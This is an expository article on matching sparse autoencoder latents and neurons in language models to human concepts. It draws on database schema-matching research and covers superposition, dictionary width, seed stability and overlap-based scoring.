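# Matching a model's learned features to human concepts when they do not correspond one to one

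## Two vocabularies that do not match term for term

Suppose two companies merge and an engineer has to combine their customer databases. One database has a field called "phone", and the other has "home phone", "work phone" and "cell phone". No field in the second database is equivalent to "phone" in the first. If the engineer copies every "phone" number into "home phone", some of them will be office lines. If she copies in the other direction, she has to fit three numbers into a field meant for one. A two-column list of equivalent terms cannot record that "phone" covers all three.

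Researchers who interpret neural networks face a similar problem. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that come from training rather than from a programmer. During training, the network comes to represent properties of its input, such as "this text is in French", which researchers call features. They want to know which features correspond to which human concepts, where a concept is a category like "French text" or, for testing, the set of inputs to which the category applies. Often one feature corresponds to several concepts, or one concept to several features. Database researchers have worked since the early 1980s on vocabularies that do not match term for term. The question is how much of their experience applies to a vocabulary that a network learned and no person wrote.

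### How databases come to disagree

Database researchers use the term "semantic heterogeneity" for differences in meaning between data systems that independent parties built for the same domain. *The Many Forms of a Single Fact* (Kent, 1988) is an early catalogue of the problem. Kent took one fact, that a certain salesman serves a certain territory, and listed about three dozen ways to store it. The territory can have its own field in the salesman's record, or take up three fields (country, region, district). It can be a code inside the salesman's number, or share an "assignment" field with a product code. If each territory keeps its own files at its own headquarters, the territory may not appear in the data, since it is the same for every salesman on file.

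Kent disputed the assumption that a simple fact always occupies a simple pair of fields. He wrote that facts sometimes correspond "to a bundle of data elements, or to a fragment of one". He also pointed out that two databases can be very hard to combine even when they hold the same information in the same type of structure and use the same software product.

In most of Kent's examples, the same fact is recorded in different forms. Sheth and Larson (1990), in *Federated Database Systems for Managing Distributed, Heterogeneous, and Autonomous Databases*, dealt with databases that cooperate while remaining under separate control, where differences in meaning are harder to avoid. They spoke of semantic heterogeneity when two parties disagree about what overlapping data means or what it is for, and distinguished this from differences between database products. In 2005 the database researcher Alon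 Halevy argued in "Why Your Data Won't Mix" that such disagreement is inevitable. Independent parties who each write a schema (the list of a database's tables and fields) for the same domain will almost always write different ones.

The longer classifications run to about forty kinds of mismatch. Four will do here.

In a naming mismatch, two names refer to one thing, or one name refers to two things. *Semantic Integration Research in the Database Community* (Doan and Halevy, 2004) gives the example of a field called "area", which may hold a house's location in one database and its floor space in another. The phone case is a generalization mismatch, with one broad term on one side and several narrower terms on the other. In an aggregation mismatch, the two sides divide the same population along different lines. For example, one agency groups the American states into census regions and another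 groups them into federal regions. A region on one list may then overlap several on the other without matching any. Finally, an item is missing when one side has a term for something and the other has none.

Naming mismatches are fairly easy to fix in a word-for-word list. Once the engineer learns that "area" means location here, she can correct the entry. Correcting the list doesn't help with the other three kinds, because the required counterpart does not exist.

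Practitioners advise that when the terms of one system have no one-to-one counterparts in the other, translation becomes very difficult and one must find the mappings some other way. This advice appears in reference works and is sensible, but it is not an experimental result, and it includes no method for finding the mappings.

Some evidence bears on the claim of difficulty. Rahm and Bernstein (2001), in *A survey of approaches to automatic schema matching*, found that most matching programs of the time paired each element with the most similar element on the other side, and that researchers had hardly studied cases with several elements on a side. Doan and Halevy explain why those cases are harder. Between two schemas of a hundred fields each, there are 10,000 candidate pairs, which a program can check one by one, but there is no limit to the number of formulas that might combine several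 fields into one. Matching by hand is also slow. Doan and Halevy describe a project at the telecommunications company GTE to integrate 40 databases with 27,000 elements between them, where the planners estimated that finding and documenting the matches would take more than 12 person-years without the original developers. The estimate covers the whole job, including the easy matches, so it doesn't measure how much work the harder cases add.

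### What a correspondence contains

If a word-for-word list is too poor a format, the obvious repair is to let each line of the list say more. People who work with ontologies (formal descriptions of the classes in a domain and the relations between them) have done this. They call one line a correspondence, and Osman, Pileggi and Ben Yahia (2023), in *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching*, write it as

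$$c = \langle e_1,\; e_2,\; r,\; \theta \rangle$$

Here $e_1$ is an item from the first vocabulary and $e_2$ an item from the second. The relation $r$ may be that the two items are equivalent, that one is broader than the other, that they overlap, or that they exclude each other. The last entry, $\theta$, is a confidence value between 0 and 1, which many people leave out when they write correspondences by hand. This notation lets the engineer correctly record that "phone" is broader than "home phone", instead of wrongly listing them as equivalents.

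Osman and colleagues describe the confidence value as the degree to which the matching program "believes" that the stated relation holds, but they add that for equivalence it reflects how similar the two items are. These are different quantities. A 0.7 in the last column could mean that the program is 70 percent confident that two categories are identical, or that the categories share 70 percent of their members.

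An alignment is a set of correspondences between two vocabularies. In general it is partial, because some items have no counterpart, and many-to-many, because others have several. Rahm and Bernstein classify correspondences by the number of items on each side.

- In a 1:1 correspondence, one item answers to one item. "Price" in one schema equals "amount" in the other.
- In a 1:n correspondence, one item answers to several. "Name" on one side supplies both "first name" and "last name" on the other. Read in the opposite direction, the same case is n:1.
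- In an m:n correspondence, several items answer to several. Rahm and Bernstein's example has four columns, spread over a table of books and a table of publishers, that together yield two columns in a single combined table.

The count depends on what one treats as a single correspondence, so Rahm and Bernstein distinguish the number of items within a single correspondence from the number across the whole alignment. In the phone case, the engineer can write three separate lines, in which "phone" is broader than "home phone", than "work phone", and than "cell phone". Each line is 1:1, and only the alignment as a whole is 1:n. She can also write one line, in which "phone" equals the three narrower fields taken together. This is a complex correspondence, since one side is an expression built from several terms. The single line makes a stronger claim because it rules out a fourth kind of phone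 number, such as a fax line, that belongs under "phone" but has no field on the other side, whereas the three separate lines allow for one.

Whether two terms match also depends on the purpose of the match. Rahm and Bernstein note that "salary" and "income" may count as the same thing in a payroll application and as different things in tax reporting. So even in databases, where people defined the terms, it may be impossible to say whether two terms match until someone specifies the purpose.

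### The network's vocabulary

It is not obvious what the terms are in the network's vocabulary. A language model takes in text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of a small model that produced 512 numbers per token. Each of the 512 positions in the vector is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation.

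A direction is a set of weights on the neurons in fixed proportion, such as 3 for one neuron, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. An activation vector's value along a direction is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. A single neuron is the special case in which only that neuron has a nonzero weight.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that people regard as unrelated, so a network's neurons do not serve as a list of its terms. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their own model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages with which a browser asks for a web page). Kent's catalogue includes a similar case, a field that holds the manager's name for local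 salesmen and the territory for all the others, but a flag in the same record shows which meaning applies. A neuron has no such flag, so determining which of the four kinds of text is present requires information from the rest of the activation vector.

One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of another, an error called interference.

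This arrangement can work because most features are absent from most inputs. Few inputs involve Korean, and fewer still combine Korean with an HTTP request, so two features that share space seldom interfere with each other.

A polysemantic neuron is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample with two features and two neurons, where each feature starts on its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

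Bricken and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different token. The model's loss is the average negative log probability it gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both features, even though the model has no superposition. Whatever their cause, polysemantic neurons are a good reason to stop using neurons as the list of terms.

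### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list of terms

The tool that Bricken and colleagues used to get a better list is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions, which it draws from a long list that it also learns. Each entry in the list is a latent, with a direction and, on any given input, an activation value. The whole list is the SAE's learned dictionary. (Bricken and colleagues call the entries "features"; the separate word keeps the estimate apart from the thing it estimates.)

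The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a value for every latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b_d$ from its input, takes the dot product of the result with one learned direction per latent (the rows of the matrix $W_e$), and adds a constant for each latent from $b_e$. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, so each latent is either inactive (exactly zero) or active (positive).

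The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation vector from those values:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a vector of length one, the direction of latent $i$ in the space of activations.

Training adjusts the matrices and the constants to reduce a loss with two parts. Bricken and colleagues used the mean squared error of the reconstruction plus a so-called L1 penalty on the latents' activation values. Over $N$ activation vectors that amounts to

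$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big( \lVert x^j - \hat{x}^j \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x^j) \Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a number that the researchers choose. The first term rewards accuracy. The second charges for every unit of activation, so that it pays to turn a latent on only if doing so cuts the squared error by more than $\lambda$ times the latent's value. That pressure is what keeps the number of active latents small.

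The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. Suppose that, after subtracting $b_d$, an activation vector lies exactly along one latent's direction and has length $a$. If the other latents are zero, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The best value for the latent is therefore $\lambda/2$ below the true one, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, so a weakly present feature can go undetected.

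Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors. The smallest learned dictionary had 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons, and the largest had 131,072. They studied one with 4,096 most closely. Working out thousands of values from 512 numbers is impossible in general. It becomes possible only if nearly all of the values are zero, and even then the exact version of the problem is computationally intractable in the worst case. The team tried several stronger methods but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

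An SAE is trained to reconstruct activation vectors using few active latents. Its loss includes no human concepts and nothing about what the network goes on to do with its activations, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the latents correspond to anything a person would recognise. Bricken and colleagues were also agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

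Here are the two kinds of vocabulary side by side.

| | Database schema or ontology | Learned dictionary of an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the terms? | People, for a purpose of their own | Nobody; training produced them |
| Do the terms come with documentation? | Often, though of uneven quality | No; researchers write descriptions afterwards, from the inputs on which a latent is active |
| Is membership yes-or-no or graded? | Usually yes-or-no: an item belongs to a class or it does not | Graded: zero or any positive value, so a yes-or-no answer needs a threshold |
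| Can one read an entry independently of the others? | Usually, apart from shared and conditional fields like those in Kent's catalogue | Only in part: one can compute each latent's value separately, but other active features may have contributed to it |

The left-hand column describes databases in fairly good order. Doan and Halevy call the documentation that engineers find "sketchy, incorrect, and outdated", and the people who created the data have often moved on, retired or forgotten about it. Rahm and Bernstein concluded that a matching program should only propose candidates for a person to accept, reject or change, because much of a schema's meaning is never written down. That person knows that someone meant something by "phone", and may still be able to ask them what it was. A researcher deciding whether to accept a label for a latent has no author to ask, and has to rely on the inputs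 on which the latent is active and the effects of changing its value.

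## Choosing the units to map on the model's side

Unlike a database, a network has no schema, so a researcher must first choose which units to map. She can use the neurons, train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and use its latents, or treat a group of latents as a single unit. The neurons are already part of the network, but the latents depend on how she trains the SAE, and two SAEs trained on the same layer can differ in more than half of their latents.

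### The case for neurons

Using neurons as the units requires no extra training, and everyone who studies the model gets the same list. Neuron values also make up the whole activation vector, whereas an SAE's reconstruction always has some error that none of its latents captures. But many neurons are polysemantic, and most researchers concluded that explaining a model's behaviour in terms of neurons would require far too many of them.

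Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by looking for circuits, which are small sets of units that together account for one behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model that should favour "are" over "is" after "The parents". They estimated each unit's influence on that preference, kept the most influential units and set the others to their average values. The circuit is faithful if the preference remains. They also averaged out only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, so circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of latents.

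Earlier comparisons favoured latents partly because researchers measured the output of a layer's MLP block (the part that contains these neurons), after a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence closed the rest of the gap between neurons and latents.

This makes neurons good units for some purposes, but it does not make them a general vocabulary.

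The test sentences came from four templates, and a neuron that matters for agreement in those sentences may respond to something unrelated in Korean text. A narrow task serves the same purpose as the flag in Kent's shared field, because the neuron may have only one meaning within that task. Outside the task, nothing indicates which meaning applies.

### How width changes the list

The most obvious setting of an SAE is its width, the number of latents in its dictionary. In a wider dictionary trained on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. This is called splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a wider dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

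Splitting can go further than the network's features warrant. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while one with nine can give each combination its own latent and activate only that one. Training rewards having few active latents, so it favours the nine-latent dictionary, which may then have no latent for "blue".

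In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Among other things, the model tracks whether the correct name came first or second. Two latents would be enough for that, but the SAEs repeatedly used ten or more, each active on a small set of sentences with no evident meaning in common.

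To test whether the training objective was responsible, Makelov and colleagues made artificial data from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. The clusters have opposite centres, each at distance 2 from the origin, with random scatter of variance 1 in every dimension. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. They compared the best version of it with an SAE of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the data distribution. The 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss across the sparsity penalties they tried. They estimated the losses for unlimited data, so collecting more data would not change the result.

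The average squared length of a point is 104, of which the centre contributes 4 and the scatter 100. Two latents can reconstruct little beyond the centre's 4, while a thousand can also capture some of the scatter. A larger dictionary can therefore lower the loss by fitting scatter, so a low loss is poor evidence that the dictionary has the right number of latents. Makelov and colleagues also caution that a distinction people find simple need not be part of the best sparse description of the model's states.

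Some new latents in a wider dictionary capture content the smaller dictionary missed, rather than splitting an existing latent. Leask and colleagues took latents from a dictionary of 1,536 and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768 trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its similarity to every existing latent was below about 0.7. Above that threshold, it usually made the reconstruction worse because the same content was counted twice. The larger dictionary had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure".

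They wanted to know whether latents are canonical, meaning that the list is unique, complete and made of units that do not break down further. The transplants are evidence against completeness. To test the last property, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein became a combination that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decompositions show that many latents are partly composite without fully describing each one.

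### Dictionaries that are too narrow or too sparse

Wide dictionaries can split terms, but a narrow one isn't necessarily safer, because narrow dictionaries merge features that tend to occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this merging "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*.

Suppose a network has a feature for music and a perpendicular feature for jazz, which is active only when music is. On 30% of inputs music is active alone, on 10% both are active, and each has strength 1. The dictionary has room for one latent, and we would like it to represent music. If its direction leans away from music towards jazz by an angle $\theta$, and there is no constant term, the average squared error is

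$$0.5 - \big[\,0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2\,\big]$$

where 0.5 is the average squared length of the activation vectors and the bracket is the part that the latent captures. Pointing exactly at music ($\theta = 0$) gives an error of 0.10. The minimum, about 0.07, is at 17 degrees. So the best latent for reconstruction is a music latent with some jazz mixed in. (The probabilities are from one of the cases that Chanin and colleagues analysed.) If the two features tend to avoid each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the other one instead.

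One test of hedging in a real model added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. The measure of hedging was this shift minus the shift expected from chance. Hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. However, widening the dictionary worsens absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover.

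The average number of latents active at once, called L0, also matters. Some SAEs, called TopK SAEs, fix it directly by keeping only the $k$ largest values. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, whereas researchers had mostly treated it as a matter of how much accuracy they preferred to trade for simplicity. They built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with L0 set to 11 recovered the features exactly. With L0 at 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, and at 5 every latent was a mixture.

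Comparing reconstruction error, the usual check, would not have caught this. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features held to the same limit. The SAE's incorrect dictionary has the lower error because each of its few active latents covers parts of several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions and choosing the L0 at which it is lowest. In the artificial data, this was the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best performance at detecting known concepts from a few latents. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

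### Different seeds, different latents

Another question is whether different training runs produce the same latents. A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. If latents were simply features that already existed in the model, the seed should hardly affect them.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. But their dictionaries were fairly small and used the L1 penalty described earlier. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner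 in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

Some of the unshared latents are meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the dictionary trained with the other seed was active on characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the citation latent was missing.

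In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at what the unshared latents have in common. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent recurs under another seed. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. The unstable latents in this second group were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. Deleting them had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

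Individual unstable directions are hard to reproduce, but directions from one seed gave a good approximation to the space spanned by another seed's unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had generic directions and 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 under nearly every seed, while the latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to cause instability, though it may not be the only cause.

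The database comparison is useful even before any human concept is involved, because two dictionaries of the same network can differ in the same ways. They can differ by generalization (one has a single latent where the other has three), by aggregation (they divide the same space along different lines) or by a missing item. When the division is arbitrary but the space is stable, the group of latents is a better candidate for a term than any of its members, but someone then has to describe the structure inside the group, which may be a curve rather than a set of separate items.

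Features can be stable across seeds and still be wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher $k$. Choosing $k$ for stability alone would therefore lead to a low value, which is where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the worst mixing. Mixing follows correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so different runs can reproduce the same mistake.

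### The case for atomic features

So far, latents look like a rather unreliable vocabulary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most direct argument that there is a fixed list underneath. They postulate that the representation $f(x)$ of any text $x$ is exactly a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions, called atoms, and the $z_i(x)$ are their strengths, which are never negative. At most $K$ atoms are active on any text. The directions may overlap, but no combination of up to $2K$ of them may come close to cancelling out.

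If the texts also contain a rich enough variety of combinations of atoms, the list is provably unique in a strong sense. No rival list can describe every text exactly with fewer active entries, and a rival with fewer entries in total must use at least twice as many active entries on some text. The proof assumes the postulate, so it does not show that atoms exist.

The recovery principle explains how fixed atoms could produce dictionaries that vary. A dictionary too small to hold every atom will contain close approximations to the most common ones, and it recovers more atoms as it grows. An atom is recovered if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the dictionary's capacity. The proof requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes appears without the other, that the dictionary uses the right sparsity, and that training gets reasonably close to the best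 possible loss. A separate version covers features in a hierarchy, such as jazz within music.

They derive three predictions from this and test them on two embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector), using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

- Many latents in a small dictionary should have counterparts in every larger one. Of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a match in each of the five larger sizes.
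- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the figure was never above 15% and usually close to zero.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and their special cases. On labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, average recovery at every level was best at the two largest sizes.

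The last prediction implies that a general latent lost to splitting as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues found examples of this. They explain it with a family of three atoms, for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent for the family, the best choice is a general pet latent. With two, it is better to have "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent. In one of their examples, the general latent no longer disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active latents, so some of what researchers call splitting may result from setting L0 too low.

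These results support the theory, but they are not very demanding tests of it. The recovery principle contains an unspecified constant, so it predicts "many" matches rather than a specific share such as 70%. The experiments also cover only embedding models, while most of the evidence of instability comes from the inner layers of text-generating models.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing percentages of dictionaries of different sizes. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, which is only 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. Nearly all of the small dictionary's latents can therefore persist across seeds while most of the large dictionary's latents change. This reading fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents are active more than twice as often as unstable ones. Some of the unshared latents that Paulo and Belrose found were active quite often, which complicates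 it a little.

The crowded plane is a more substantive difference. Any three directions in a plane can combine to cancel out, so 20 features in one plane violate the postulate, and the theory gives no reason to expect that an SAE can separate them. Perhaps networks have atoms in some regions of activation space and only stable subspaces in others. Testing this would require training SAEs with several seeds at each of several widths on the same inner layer, with L0 chosen properly for each. If the theory is right, the latents that persist across widths should also be the ones that recur across seeds, and their number should grow with width. If some subspaces never resolve into repeatable directions, the postulate is too strong for those regions.

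### Checks before a latent becomes a term

Researchers who cannot wait for that experiment can use the following procedure to choose a vocabulary. It combines checks from the studies above, though none of those studies used the whole procedure.

1. Choose the sparsity. Train at several values of L0 and record the reconstruction error and the average similarity between latent directions for each. Prefer a value near the minimum of the similarity, even if another gives a better reconstruction for its L0. If in doubt, start high and come down: in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, an SAE that started too high recovered when they lowered L0, but one that started too low never fully did.
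2. Vary the width. Train at least one narrower dictionary and two wider ones, since a general latent may vanish at one size and return at the next. For each latent, record whether it has no counterpart, one or several. The similarity threshold needs checking for each model; Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.
3. Vary the seed and nothing else. Record the share of runs in which each latent recurs, along with how often it is active. Two runs are too few. A latent with an even chance of recurring will turn up in all of four further runs about 6% of the time. Published dictionaries may not help, because the widely used Gemma Scope collection used the same seed throughout, as Paulo and Belrose learned from its makers.
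4. Vary the training text. Record which latents persist, and how common the relevant inputs were in each set. A latent for chess openings may be missing only because the second set had no chess in it.
5. Repeat the seed comparison on a copy of the network with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this, few latents were stable, yet automatically written descriptions could still score well. A convincing description is therefore no substitute for the other checks.

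A latent that recurs across seeds and keeps a single counterpart across widths can go into the mapping as its own term. If it has several counterparts, the researcher should record them as narrower or overlapping terms instead of choosing the closest. If only the subspace it spans with other latents recurs, the researcher should enter that group of latents as one term. A latent that fails all these checks may still be useful for studying the dictionary it came from, but its entry should include that dictionary's width, L0, seed and training data, because the same index in another dictionary refers to a different latent.

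## Scoring one feature against one concept

To find which concept a latent corresponds to, researchers usually treat both as sets of tokens. The concept is the set $C$ of tokens that labellers judged it to apply to. The latent's firing set $N$ is the set of tokens on which its activation exceeds a threshold, often zero. Researchers then score the match by how much the two sets overlap.

### Measuring the overlap

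Precision is the share of the firing set that belongs to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept on which the latent fires. F1 (their harmonic mean) and intersection over union (IoU) each combine the two into one number:

$$P = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N|}, \qquad R = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|N \cap C|}{|N|+|C|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N \cup C|}$$

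F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. IoU equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so the two measures rank latents identically and reporting both adds little. Plain accuracy would be a poor choice because most concepts are rare. If a concept is true of 400 tokens in a text of 10,000, a latent that never fires classifies 96% of the tokens correctly.

Even F1 can leave out a lot of information. Suppose the concept is "French text", which is true of 400 of the 10,000 tokens, and there are three candidate latents.

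| The latent fires on | Tokens in firing set | Of those, French | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipes | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Any Romance language | 1,600 | 400 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Recipes in any language | 400 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All three latents have the same F1, but they are useful for different things. The French-recipe latent fires only on French text, so its firing shows that a text is French, but it misses French text that isn't a recipe. The Romance-language latent is useful for ruling French out, since it fires on all French text as well as on other Romance languages. The general recipe latent is not reliable for either purpose.

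Measures that ignore precision or recall altogether do worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires on the dogs and cats in a set of six animal pictures. "Animal" has a precision of 1 for this neuron and "dog" has a recall of 1, but only the correct concept, "pet", has an IoU of 1. (They treat the neuron's firing as the truth, so they use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round. F1 and IoU are the same either way.)

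One study tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a concept's labels in one test and adding extra labels in another, then checking whether the score fell. Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Perhaps the most common check, showing people the inputs with the highest activations and asking whether a description fits them, failed. It measures only precision, so the description "animal" would get a perfect score for a feature that responds only to dogs.

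### Naming the relation

People who map thesauri and library subject headings to each other avoid the problem by recording how each pair of terms is related. The World Wide Web Consortium's *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009) provides five relations for this purpose.

- `exactMatch` links two concepts that people can confidently use interchangeably across a wide range of search applications.
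- `closeMatch` links two concepts that are similar enough to be interchangeable in some of those applications.
- `broadMatch` points to a broader concept, so "A broadMatch B" means that B is the broader of the two.
- `narrowMatch` is the inverse and points to a narrower concept.
- `relatedMatch` links concepts that are associated without either one containing the other.

The standard also restricts what people may conclude from these links. An exact match cannot also be a broad, narrow or related match. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. This doesn't hold for close matches, because small differences could add up. Differences between firing sets can add up too. If two latents from different dictionaries each have an IoU of 0.8 with "French text", their IoU with each other can be as low as 0.6, because each may miss a different fifth of the French tokens.

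A researcher could keep the same kind of record for latents, using precision and recall to decide which relation to enter. The table below uses a cut-off of 0.9. That number is arbitrary, so she should choose the cut-off before she sees the scores.

| Precision | Recall | Relation of the latent to the concept | SKOS property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 0.9 or more | Close, or exact if it holds on varied texts | `closeMatch` or `exactMatch` |
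| 0.9 or more | Below 0.9 | Narrower | `broadMatch` |
| Below 0.9 | 0.9 or more | Broader | `narrowMatch` |
| Below 0.9 | Below 0.9 | Overlapping, if the overlap is well above chance | None |
| Near zero | Near zero | Related, if the two occur in the same passages | `relatedMatch` |

SKOS has no property for partial overlap, so the record needs a custom property for it. The record should also include the overlap counts, since a latent that covers 1% of a concept and one that covers 80% can both be labeled "narrower" than the concept. The researcher's confidence in the relation should go in a separate column from the overlap.

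### Why the relation can change

A latent's relation to a concept is less stable than the relation between two terms in a thesaurus, because the latent's activations are graded and a researcher sees them only on a sample of text. In a thesaurus, "French" is narrower than "Romance language" regardless of which documents a librarian looks at.

Changing the threshold alone can change how a feature relates to a concept. Suppose that the Romance-language latent is more active on French than on Spanish or Italian. With a threshold of zero, it fires on 1,600 tokens, including all 400 French ones, so it is broader than "French text" and has an F1 of 0.40. With a threshold of 2, it might fire on 420 tokens, of which 380 are French, which makes it a close match with an F1 of 0.93. With a threshold of 5, it might fire on 100 tokens, all of them French, which makes it narrower than the concept, with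 an F1 of 0.40 again.

Some researchers instead count a latent as firing only on its top few percent of inputs, which fixes the size of the firing set in advance. If the cut-off is the top 1% of 10,000 tokens, no latent can fire on more than 100 of the 400 French tokens, so none can score above 0.40. Correlation needs no threshold, but it also reduces the comparison to one number, so it does not show whether the latent or the concept is broader.

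In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ largest latent values survive, so whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents. A latent can have a positive score on an input and still not fire, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Whether a concept applies need not depend on what else is in the input. For example, a home phone number is still a home number however many other fields the customer's record contains.

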